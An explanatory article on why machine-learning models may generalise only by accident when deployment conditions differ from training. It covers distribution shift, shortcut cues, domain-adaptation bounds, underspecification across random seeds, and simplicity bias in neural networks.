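# Generalisation that does not depend on accidental similarity between training and deployment

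## What is generalisation, and when is it an accident?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. The examples might be emails that people have marked as spam, or X-rays with a doctor's diagnosis attached. A training procedure adjusts a model (a function that takes an input and returns an output) until its outputs match the answers in the examples. People already have those answers, so the model is useful only if it also gives correct outputs for new inputs, which is called generalisation.

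Most of the mathematics of learning covers the case where new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. In practice the source often changes, as when a hospital buys a model trained on another hospital's patients or a camera moves to a new site. Some models keep working through such changes and some fail badly. A model that keeps working may have learned something that holds in both places, or it may depend on a resemblance between them that nobody noticed or arranged. The two kinds of model can perform equally well as long as the resemblance lasts.

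### Errors, distributions and the classic guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the basic terms with a newcomer to a Pacific island learning which papayas are tasty. The newcomer tastes some papayas, notes the colour and softness of each, and looks for a rule that predicts taste from these features. A *distribution* describes how often each combination of colour, softness and taste occurs. The newcomer sees only a sample from it. A *loss* scores a single prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The average loss over the tasted papayas is the *training error*. The average loss over the whole distribution is the *true error*, which is the chance of a mistake on the next papaya. The *deployment error* is the average loss under the conditions in which people use the rule, and it is the error that matters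 in the end.

The newcomer can compute only the training error, so the natural choice is the rule that makes it lowest. This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), and ordinary training is a version of it. ERM can fail even when the next papaya comes from the same island. A rule that memorises every tasted papaya and calls all others "not tasty" has zero training error but may do no better than random guessing on the next fruit. The usual remedy is to fix a limited set of candidate rules before looking at the data.

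A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of papayas gets one sampled papaya right with probability below 1 − ε, and gets m independently sampled papayas all right with probability below (1 − ε)^m. With ε at 5% and 100 papayas, that probability is below about 0.6%. A longer list of candidates gives more chances for some bad rule to get every sampled papaya right, and adding up those chances shows how many examples suffice. For a million candidates, about 370 examples are enough to reduce to 1% the risk that any rule with an error above 5% gets them all right.

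Counting candidates no longer works when there are infinitely many of them, as there are for any model with continuously adjustable settings. A theorem from the 1980s by Blumer and colleagues, which Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) restate in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, replaces the count with the *VC dimension*: the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "tasty if softer than some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because given two papayas they can never call the harder one tasty and the softer one not. Suppose the VC dimension is d and one of the candidates is exactly right. Then, for some constant C, if the number of examples satisfies

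m ≥ (C · d / ε) · log(1 / (δε)),

every candidate that fits all the examples has a true error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring the logarithm, an error of ε costs about d/ε examples.

The theorem assumes that training and future inputs come from the same distribution, because it uses ε for two probabilities. In the argument about bad rules, ε is the chance that a *training* example exposes the rule's mistakes. In the conclusion, it is the chance of a mistake on a *future* input. These are the same number only if the two distributions match. If a rule errs only on green papayas and the sample contains none, the sample cannot expose the mistake, however large it is. Aaronson and colleagues compare this assumption to an exam that contains only the types of problem covered in class. They add that the theorem explains little about modern neural networks even when conditions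 stay the same, since the VC dimension of such networks is usually far too large for the data available.

Raginsky and Recht (2026) point out in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* that practitioners only have finite data sets, and that no test on those could verify, even in principle, the assumption that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They prefer to start from a bound that doesn't involve probabilities, in which error on new data is at most error on old data plus a measure of how dissimilar the two data sets are. This approach still needs an assumption, but makes it explicit in the dissimilarity term.

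### When the distribution changes

A *distribution shift* is any difference between training conditions and deployment conditions, and inputs from conditions that differ in some stated respect are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the effect on a model f as

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where R_P(f) is the error on the training distribution P, R_Q(f) is the error on the deployment distribution Q, and Δ(f) is the price of moving from one to the other. As it stands this is bookkeeping, because Δ is simply whatever makes the sum come out right. Its use is in showing how far the classic guarantee reaches. More data from P helps to find a model with a small R_P(f), and the theorem puts no limit on Δ(f). In fact no method can limit Δ without some assumption about how P and Q are related. Zhao gives three ways for Δ to be large: the new inputs may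 lie in a region that the training data did not cover, the correct answers may follow a different rule, or the model may rely on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but need not do so elsewhere.

The standard way to classify distribution shifts is by which part of the distribution changes. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a cat and dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then used on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training data contained no cartoons.

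In *label shift*, the mix of correct answers changes, but the kinds of inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Diagnosis is the usual example, since a disease can become rarer without its symptoms changing. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people, and half the patients in the training data are sick. Then 80% of those with the symptom have the disease. If only one patient in ten is sick in deployment, the figure drops to about 31%, and a model that still predicts disease whenever the symptom is present will raise mostly false alarms.

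*Concept shift* occurs when the right answer for the same input changes. Americans in different regions use different words for soft drinks, so a translation that is correct in one state may sound odd in another.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found half a dozen names for the general phenomenon, and definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other on whether the relation between input and answer stays fixed. They propose defining the categories by cause. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs determine the answer, and label shift (their term is prior probability shift) for problems in which the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Knowing the causal direction gives a reason to expect that the part assumed to be fixed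 really is fixed, which the name "covariate shift" alone does not. Zhao regards using the name without checking that part as the most common mistake in the area.

Which part changes also seems to depend on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision because people label images consistently, while changes in the relation between input and answer are common in tables of records because the tables leave out variables that matter. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method for identifying which part changed after a model's performance has dropped, using the example of a model that trains on data from West Virginia and does worse in Maryland. The method measures the model's error on each kind of input in each state, then averages both sets of errors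 over the same mix of inputs. Any remaining gap cannot come from the mix, so the relation between inputs and answers must differ. The comparison works only for kinds of input that occur in both states.

### Two cues

A model with a good training record can still have a large Δ. Suppose a model must answer yes or no using two cues. One is stable and points to the right answer 80% of the time everywhere. The other is a shortcut that is right 90% of the time in training but 20% in deployment. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a set-up of this form, in which the two cues make their mistakes independently.

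Let ERM choose between two rules, "follow the stable cue" and "follow the shortcut". Their training errors are 20% and 10%, so it takes the shortcut. Li expresses each cue's reliability as a correlation with the right answer, from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). The stable cue has γ = 0.6, and the shortcut has ρ_train = 0.8 and ρ_test = −0.6. Given enough data, ERM picks the shortcut whenever ρ_train > γ, and the resulting extra error in deployment is

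(γ − ρ_test) / 2 = (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6.

The chosen rule is wrong 80% of the time, while the rejected one would have been wrong 20% of the time. The shortcut's reliability in deployment can't affect the choice, because the learner has no data on it.

Collecting more data of the same sort makes ERM more likely to select the shortcut. Li shows that with n training examples this happens with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ_train − γ)²/8). At 1,000 examples this lower bound is already 99.3%. Pooling data from several *environments* (separate sources such as hospitals or camera sites) does not help by itself, because only the shortcut's average accuracy affects the choice. If two sites contribute equally, a cue that is right 99% of the time at one and 81% at the other counts as a 90% cue. Averaging hides the difference between the sites, which is the only sign that the cue is unstable.

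Real learners can combine cues instead of choosing one. Li covers a simple case of this, logistic regression, which gives each cue a weight, with a ridge penalty that discourages large weights. The threshold is the same. With two yes-or-no cues, the weights affect the prediction only when the cues disagree, and then the cue with the larger weight determines it. The cues disagree on 26 of every 100 training inputs, and the shortcut is right on 18 of those 26, so it gets the larger weight.

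When the stable cue is perfect, however, the regression still gives some weight to the shortcut, but never enough to overrule the stable cue, so the model makes no mistakes in any environment. Learning a shortcut therefore does not show that a model will fail. Li presents this as a minimal model, not a general account of shortcut learning. How large networks come to prefer a shortcut during gradient training is a separate question.

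The same pattern occurs in physical systems. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise. The two movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each tended to occur with a particular background colour, which was white for horizontal pulls. In tests against a white background, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time, because it often pulled horizontally and brought the upper book down. The researchers then used a method called Cupid to find the demonstrations behind the failures and rebalanced the data, after which the success rate rose to 84%.

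### Accidental generalisation

Now suppose that the shortcut in the two-cue example had stayed as reliable in deployment as it was in training.

| Conditions | Shortcut is right | Error of shortcut rule | Error of stable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Deployment, shortcut reverses | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Deployment, shortcut persists | 90% | 10% | 20% |

In the last row, the flawed model beats the stable rule by ten points, and anyone comparing the two on deployment data would choose it, even though it is the same model as in the row above. Li ran a similar simulation with slightly different numbers, keeping the training set-up fixed and changing only the test conditions. The learned rule did worse than chance under one set of conditions and better than the stable rule under the other.

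*Accidental generalisation* is success in deployment that depends on a similarity to training that no design choice, justified assumption or check ensures. Relying on a shortcut is therefore not always an accident. If a factory stamps a red mark on every faulty part, a sorting model can succeed by looking only for red marks. The mark has no deeper connection to the fault, but the factory's procedure keeps it reliable. If a model instead relies on a cue that nobody had grounds to expect to remain stable, its success is accidental, even if the cue remains stable for years.

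A score rarely shows whether a model has generalised by accident. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or many other differences unrelated to the disease. Knowing how the company had collected its samples revealed the problem. Testing on data from another source is a better check, but a limited one. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that there is no a priori reason why a model that does well under one shift should do well under another.

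We should therefore ask which similarities between training and deployment a working system relies on, and whether anything keeps them in place. This question became urgent in hospitals in the spring of 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, and some of the rise does not point to a fault in the model, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But the mix of patients was no longer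 what the hospitals were used to, and the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses complained that there were too many.

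## Why can training data alone not guarantee good behaviour on different data?

In the two-cue example, ERM picked the shortcut because the shortcut had the lower training error. Often, in other cases, the right rule and a wrong one both fit every training example, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not help distinguish them.

### Grue and the red pixel

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this problem in 1946. Let "grue" mean green until some future date, say 1 January 2030, and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two predict different colours for 2030. Goodman argued that whether grue seems artificial and complicated depends on the language one starts from. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, green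 after that) would find "green" complicated, since they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen after that.

Aaronson and colleagues give a modern version. A network trains on photos of cats and dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every photo. One rule that fits the data is to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. Another is to give those answers when the pixel is red and the opposite answers otherwise. (This second rule is "cat XOR pixel colour", where XOR means "exclusive or".) If the pixel is yellow in deployment, the second rule mislabels every photo.

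Nobody expects a real network to fail in this way, but the classic guarantee does not explain what prevents this, because both rules have zero training error and a network can represent them about equally easily. The data, the two distributions and the list of candidate rules are the same whichever rule the network learns, so Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the explanation must lie in which rules the learning algorithm favours by default.

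### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises the problem from two rules to all possible rules. Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible inputs, and a learner knows the right answers for five of them. There are eight ways to fill in the other three answers. Whatever the learner predicts, one of these ways agrees with all three predictions, three agree with two, three with one, and one with none. Averaged over these eight ways, every learner gets 1.5 out of 3 right, the same as tossing a coin, even if it always predicts the opposite of what a sensible learner would.

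Some learning algorithms can still be better than others in practice. The average gives equal weight to every way of filling in the answers, and with more features nearly all of those ways have no pattern. We have no reason to think that real problems look like that. But the theorem does show that a learner can beat chance on unseen inputs only if its preferences suit the problem. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, note that assumptions such as smoothness or sparsity (dependence on only a few features) are enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The grue problem is harder to avoid, because it needs only two candidates and both can be reasonable.

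### A bound on the extra error

If we have to assume some relation between training and deployment, we would like to know how much a given relation is worth. The best-known answer is a bound that Shai Ben-David and co-authors published in 2010, which Zhao treats as the cleanest way into the mathematics of *domain adaptation*, the problem of carrying a model from one distribution to another. For any rule h on a fixed list of candidates,

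R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D(P, Q) + λ.

As before, R_P(h) and R_Q(h) are the rule's errors in training and deployment. The second term, D, is the *discrepancy*, the largest gap, over all pairs of candidate rules, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The last term, λ, is the *best joint error*, the lowest total of training and deployment error that any single candidate achieves.

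To prove the bound, let h* be the candidate that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in deployment is at most D higher than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which has probability at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding these up gives the bound. If the training error is 5%, the discrepancy 10% and the best joint error 3%, the deployment error is at most 18%.

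The three terms are not equally easy to estimate. Labelled training data give an estimate of the first. Estimating the discrepancy requires inputs from deployment but not the correct answers, because the discrepancy depends only on whether rules agree with each other. The best joint error depends on the correct answers in deployment, which the learner lacks. It can be large, for example under concept shift, when no single rule works well in both training and deployment. In that case, according to *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021), we cannot expect adaptation to succeed.

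A method can reduce the discrepancy, which researchers can measure, while λ, which they cannot measure, is high. One popular family of methods tries to reduce the discrepancy by training a network to convert inputs into internal features that look alike under both distributions. One part of the network performs the task, a second part predicts which distribution an input came from, and training favours features that make this prediction fail. However, *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the best joint error, λ, was much higher on such features than on those of an ordinary pre-trained network.

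In the red-pixel example the bound is useless. The rules "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" never disagree on the training photos and always disagree on the deployment photos, so a single irrelevant pixel pushes D to its maximum of 1, whichever rule the network has learned. The best joint error is 0, because "cat" is right everywhere. A network that has learned "cat" makes no mistakes, but the bound only guarantees an error of at most 100%. The bound can't be tighter because it must also cover the XOR rule, which has zero training error too but is wrong on every deployment photo. Aaronson and colleagues say that practical cases virtually never meet the condition for a useful bound. Their own theorem avoids the problem by considering only rules that depend on few features.

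### Limits on every algorithm

A better bound or a cleverer algorithm might seem to be the solution. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that there is a limit to what either could achieve. They studied learners that have labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment, and considered three assumptions:

- the training inputs and deployment inputs are similar;
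- some candidate rule has a low error on both distributions;
- the correct answer for any given input is the same in both (covariate shift).

If either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success for any algorithm.

The red pixel example shows why similarity matters. The correct answer could be "cat" in one world and "cat XOR pixel colour" in another. In each world one rule is right everywhere, so the second and third assumptions hold. The learner has the same labelled photos with a red pixel and unlabelled photos with a yellow one in both worlds, so it must make the same predictions in both. Every prediction about a yellow-pixel photo that is right in one world is wrong in the other. The learner's error rates on these photos in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one world it gets half or more of them wrong.

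A similar example shows why a good joint rule matters. Suppose the training inputs are the even numbers up to 1,000, all with the answer "yes", and the deployment inputs are the odd numbers. The candidate rules have the form "yes below some threshold, no above it", or the reverse. No such rule can separate odd from even, so the discrepancy is tiny. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no number appears in both sets. But the odd numbers might all have the answer "yes" or all "no", and there is no way to tell which from the data.

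The usual remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training data, counting an example more heavily if inputs like it are common in deployment. Ben David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, yet reweighting helps a lot on one and does severe damage on the other. They conclude that covariate shift is a rather weak assumption, despite its popularity.

Even when assumptions make learning possible, it can take a great many examples. In the classic guarantee, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, not on the number of possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that under distribution shift, the number needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This can happen even under very strong assumptions and when a short list of candidate rules includes one that is perfect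 for deployment. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from deployment, which are usually much easier to collect.

### Rare inputs and missing inputs

One assumption that works is that nothing common in deployment was too rare in training. Aaronson and colleagues express this with the *weight ratio*, an idea from earlier work on domain adaptation:

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E) / Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε.

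An event here is any set of inputs, such as "green papayas" or "green papayas that are also soft". Suppose that green papayas make up 20% of the fruit in deployment but only 2% in training, and that the two distributions differ in no other way. Then the weight ratio is 0.1 for any ε up to 20%. If a rule errs on at least a fraction ε of deployment inputs, it must err on at least ε · ρ(ε) of training inputs, so a large enough training sample will expose it. The classic guarantee therefore carries over, with ε · ρ(ε) in place of ε:

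m ≥ (C · d / (ε ρ(ε))) · log(1 / (δ ε ρ(ε))).

In the papaya case, this means a little over ten times as many examples. That increase is reasonable, and it gives a guarantee for every candidate that fits the data, as long as one candidate is exactly right in both training and deployment.

If the training sample comes from an island with no green papayas, the ratio is zero and the required number of examples is infinite. The same happens with the yellow pixel, which has probability 0 in training and 1 in deployment. The theorem works well for inputs that are underrepresented in training, but it gives no guarantee for inputs that never occur there. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes most of the cases people care about, since deployment often includes new inputs.

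### Two curves that agree inside the window

Aguilar and colleagues give an example that may seem less contrived than grue and the red pixel, using two ordinary mathematical functions. Between −π and π, the sine curve and a certain polynomial of degree nine differ by at most about 1%. Beyond π, the sine keeps oscillating while the polynomial grows towards infinity. Anyone who has data only from between −π and π has to decide which curve to continue.

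Their proposition covers any two processes that nearly agree on the training window. Let ε_W be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two processes there, n the number of observations, and σ the size of the random noise in each observation. Consider any procedure that uses the data to decide which process produced them. In the case where it does worse, its chance of being right is at most

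Φ(√n · ε_W / (2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 50% at zero and about 98% at two. When √n · ε_W is much smaller than σ, no procedure does reliably better than a coin toss. This includes choosing the model with the lowest training error, and it also includes *validation*, in which developers set aside some of the training data and compare models on it.

The condition on n matters because more data from the same window can eventually separate two processes that differ slightly inside it. If the processes differ by 0.01 and the noise is 0.5, the limit is 54% with 100 observations, 84% with 10,000 and about 98% with 40,000. If they agree exactly inside the window, as the two pixel rules do, ε_W is zero and the limit stays at 50% for any n.

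Data from just outside the window are far more informative than data from inside it. If the two processes differ by 0.5 there, which is as large as the noise, a test on 16 observations is right about 98% of the time. A test inside the window would need at least 40,000 observations to be as reliable.

Training may not find the right function even when the data could in principle identify it. In a noise-free experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on sine data from the window. Its error was 0.3% inside the window and 156% outside it. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs, instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both regions. A developer who compared the two networks inside the window would have had no reason to prefer the one that also worked outside it. Aguilar and colleagues also tested TimesFM, a pre-trained forecasting model, which continued the data roughly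 as a sine curve whether they came from the sine or from the polynomial. Its error was about 9% for the sine and nearly 100% for the polynomial. Its success on the sine therefore did not come from evidence in the data that the curve was a sine.

### Identical training, different models

If the training data don't determine which rule a model learns, something else must, and it may be chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google tested this directly in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well in training conditions. This is a problem when those models behave differently in other conditions. They distinguish underspecification from cases like the two-cue example, where the shortcut predicts better in training. Repeated training runs should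 all produce the same defect in those cases, whereas the defects should vary from run to run under underspecification.

The researchers repeated the same training several times, changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines arbitrary details such as a network's initial settings. They then compared the resulting models on the standard test and on *stress tests* under changed conditions. Across 50 copies of a common image classifier, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photos and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them.

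In one of their medical cases, they trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a camera type missing from the training data. The copies' results varied more on these images than on the standard test. There were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference. Two copies whose risk estimates were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types differed markedly in calibration on the fifth.

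Another case was a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records, using data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three network types. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers suspected that the models relied partly on hospital routine, since doctors order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients they are worried about. To test this, they shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between models. Many decisions flipped, and for two models that differed only in their seed, most of the flips affected different patients or different times.

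Time of day is not a pure shortcut, because kidney function varies over the day. But a model trained without timestamps did just as well on the standard test. The data therefore did not require the models to use the time of day, and developers could have removed this dependence without lowering measured performance.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found an even wider spread in a language task. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and trained each one further (*fine-tuned* it) to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the initial settings of a small added component and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

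They then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for detecting models that rely on superficial cues. One such cue is word overlap, where a model may assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and on pairs like this the copies scored from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. On most other categories of HANS, the seed made fairly little difference. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that treats a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words.

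Choosing the copy with the best standard score would not have helped. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, fine-tuning each of five separately pre-trained versions 20 times. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, close to zero.

### Does the seed matter in larger models?

These experiments are several years old, and BERT is tiny by current standards. The most thorough recent study uses even smaller models, because it requires hundreds of complete training runs. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. They then taught each model to compute angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on examples that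 mixed the two groups.

The models' losses at the end of pre-training fell within a 5% band, but their peak accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised best. The pre-training seed usually mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park traced the difference to how each model represented the cities internally. When they trained a poor model to copy a good model's internal representation, it went on to generalise better, but copying the good model's outputs did not help. Copying representations also helped in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models, at 160 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable settings).

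Results for larger models are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters that had received the same fine-tuning with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a score for harmful answers was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, although some of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found much more stability in a model with 14 billion parameters. Across three runs of training on mathematics, its scores on a set of hard science questions averaged 51.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points.

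Size may well help. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed that models of the same size can split into two groups, with some seeds producing a skill and others not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds that success becomes more likely as models grow. Still, three runs are few. The runs of the 14-billion-parameter model also all began from the same pre-trained network, so they could not show any effect of the pre-training seed, which had the bigger influence in Yang and Park's experiment.

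Agreement between runs also does not prove that the models have learned the right rule. In the two-cue example, nearly every run with a large training sample learns the shortcut, so someone who checked only for consistency would judge these models very reliable. Variation across seeds proves that the data did not determine which rule the model would learn, but agreement may only mean that the algorithm is strongly biased towards one rule, possibly the wrong one.

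### Choosing what to assume

Developers therefore have to assume something about how deployment relates to training, but they can choose among many assumptions. Assuming identical distributions gives the strongest guarantees, but it is also the assumption that real deployments are most likely to violate. Covariate shift is a weaker assumption and, by itself, guarantees nothing about new kinds of input. Assuming that the two distributions overlap is more useful, and developers can partly check this by collecting unlabelled inputs from deployment and looking for kinds that the training data lack. They cannot use unlabelled inputs to check whether any single rule works in both training and deployment.

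The grounds for an assumption matter as much as its strength. If the sine data record the swing of a pendulum, physics gives a good reason to expect the oscillation to continue. If they record a shop's sales over a single season, the same curve fits just as well, but there is little reason to extend it. A model that extends it may still predict later sales correctly, but that would be accidental generalisation.

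Labelled examples from deployment reduce the need for such reasoning, and the impossibility theorems apply only to learners without them. A few examples can be enough, as the comparison between 16 and 40,000 observations suggests. But they resolve the uncertainty only for the conditions they come from, and the same uncertainty arises with a second camera or a third hospital.

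## Why does training favour cues that hold only by coincidence?

In the two-cue example, the model learned the shortcut because it led to fewer mistakes than the stable cue. But models also learn shortcuts when the stable cue is perfect. An animal's shape distinguishes a cow from a camel wherever it stands, yet image classifiers often rely on grass and sand. A model that used only shape would make no training errors, so the reason classifiers rely on the background lies in how training searches for a rule.

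Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. Training starts from small random weights, then measures the loss and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It repeats these last two steps many thousands of times. When several rules fit the data, training finds some of them much sooner than others.

### The simplest cue wins

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied which cues networks learn first by building data sets in which they controlled how simple each cue was. The simplest cues need a single cut-off to separate the two classes. In a "five-slab" cue, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cut-offs.

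In one data set, every input had one simple cue and 49 complex (five-slab) cues, and each of the 50 predicted the answer perfectly. To see which cues the trained networks used, researchers shuffled some cues' values among the test examples, which breaks their link with the answer. The networks did no better than chance when the simple cue was shuffled, but shuffling all 49 others changed neither their predictions nor their confidence. Yet the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the complex cues if the simple one was missing from the data. This preference for simple rules is called *simplicity bias*.

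The bias can reduce accuracy even when conditions do not change. In another data set, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while each of the complex cues was always right. The networks still used only the simple cue and got about 95% of new examples right. Averaging several independently trained networks did not fix this, because they all relied on the same cue.

These data sets are artificial, so to explain real failures Shah and colleagues add the hypothesis that real shortcuts tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations needed artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They supply one and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

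### How one cue starves the others

*Gradient starvation* is one possible cause of this pattern. A network learns from its errors. Once one cue is enough to get an example right, that example produces almost no error, so the network learns almost nothing more from it about the other cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the theory.

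A logistic model with two cues shows the effect. The model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose both cues are always right in training, but the shortcut is stronger, with values of 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", while the stable cue has values of 1 and −1. The *error signal* is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer. With a learning rate of 1, each update adds three times the error signal to the shortcut's weight and the error signal itself to the stable cue's weight.

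| Updates | Shortcut weight | Stable weight | Error signal | Stable weight if there is no shortcut | Error signal if there is no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.500 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 1.520 | 0.507 | 0.006 | 0.878 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 1.539 | 0.513 | 0.006 | 1.171 | 0.237 |

The first update gives the stable cue the same weight with or without the shortcut. When the shortcut is present, the update also raises the score to 3 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 5. The error signal then nearly vanishes, so the stable cue's weight hardly grows. It would take about 12,000 updates to reach 1.17, compared with three without the shortcut. If the model is deployed after the third update and the shortcut reverses, the score for a "yes" input is −4.617 + 0.513 = −4.1. The model is then wrong on every input and gives the right answer a probability of less than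 2%.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove a more general version for very wide networks, which behave roughly like linear models. If two features differ in strength and occur together in the examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers two features and two classes.

They also tested the idea on photos of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Only 0.85% of the training photos showed blond men, so looking like a man was a strong cue for dark hair. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 95% of all test photos correctly, but only 40% of those showing blond men. They then added a penalty on large scores, which is meant to stop one cue from suppressing the rest. This raised accuracy on blond men to 83% but lowered overall accuracy to 92%.

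### Two skews

Both explanations so far involve a shortcut that is simpler or stronger than the stable cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether training can go wrong when the shortcut has neither advantage. In their tasks, a straight boundary based on the stable features separates the classes perfectly, while the shortcut is right only some of the time. They found two ways that linear models still come to rely on the shortcut.

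The first is a *geometric skew*. If gradient descent runs long enough on data like these, it approaches the *max-margin* rule, which has the smallest weights that still score every training example at least 1 on the correct side. A rule based on shape alone needs large weights, because in a large collection some cows look a lot like camels. A rule that also uses the background can classify most animals by background and needs shape only to correct the few in unusual places. Fewer of those animals are hard to classify by shape, so smaller weights are enough.

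Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the unusual animals alone, divided by the size needed for all of them. If the background has the value 1 or −1, its weight w in the max-margin rule satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6, so reversing the background changes the score by at least 1.2. That is enough to misclassify any animal that had a score of 1. When r = 0.9, w is at most 0.11, so a reversal does little harm. The theorem depends on the required weights growing with the number of examples, which Nagarajan and colleagues measured on two standard image collections but did not explain.

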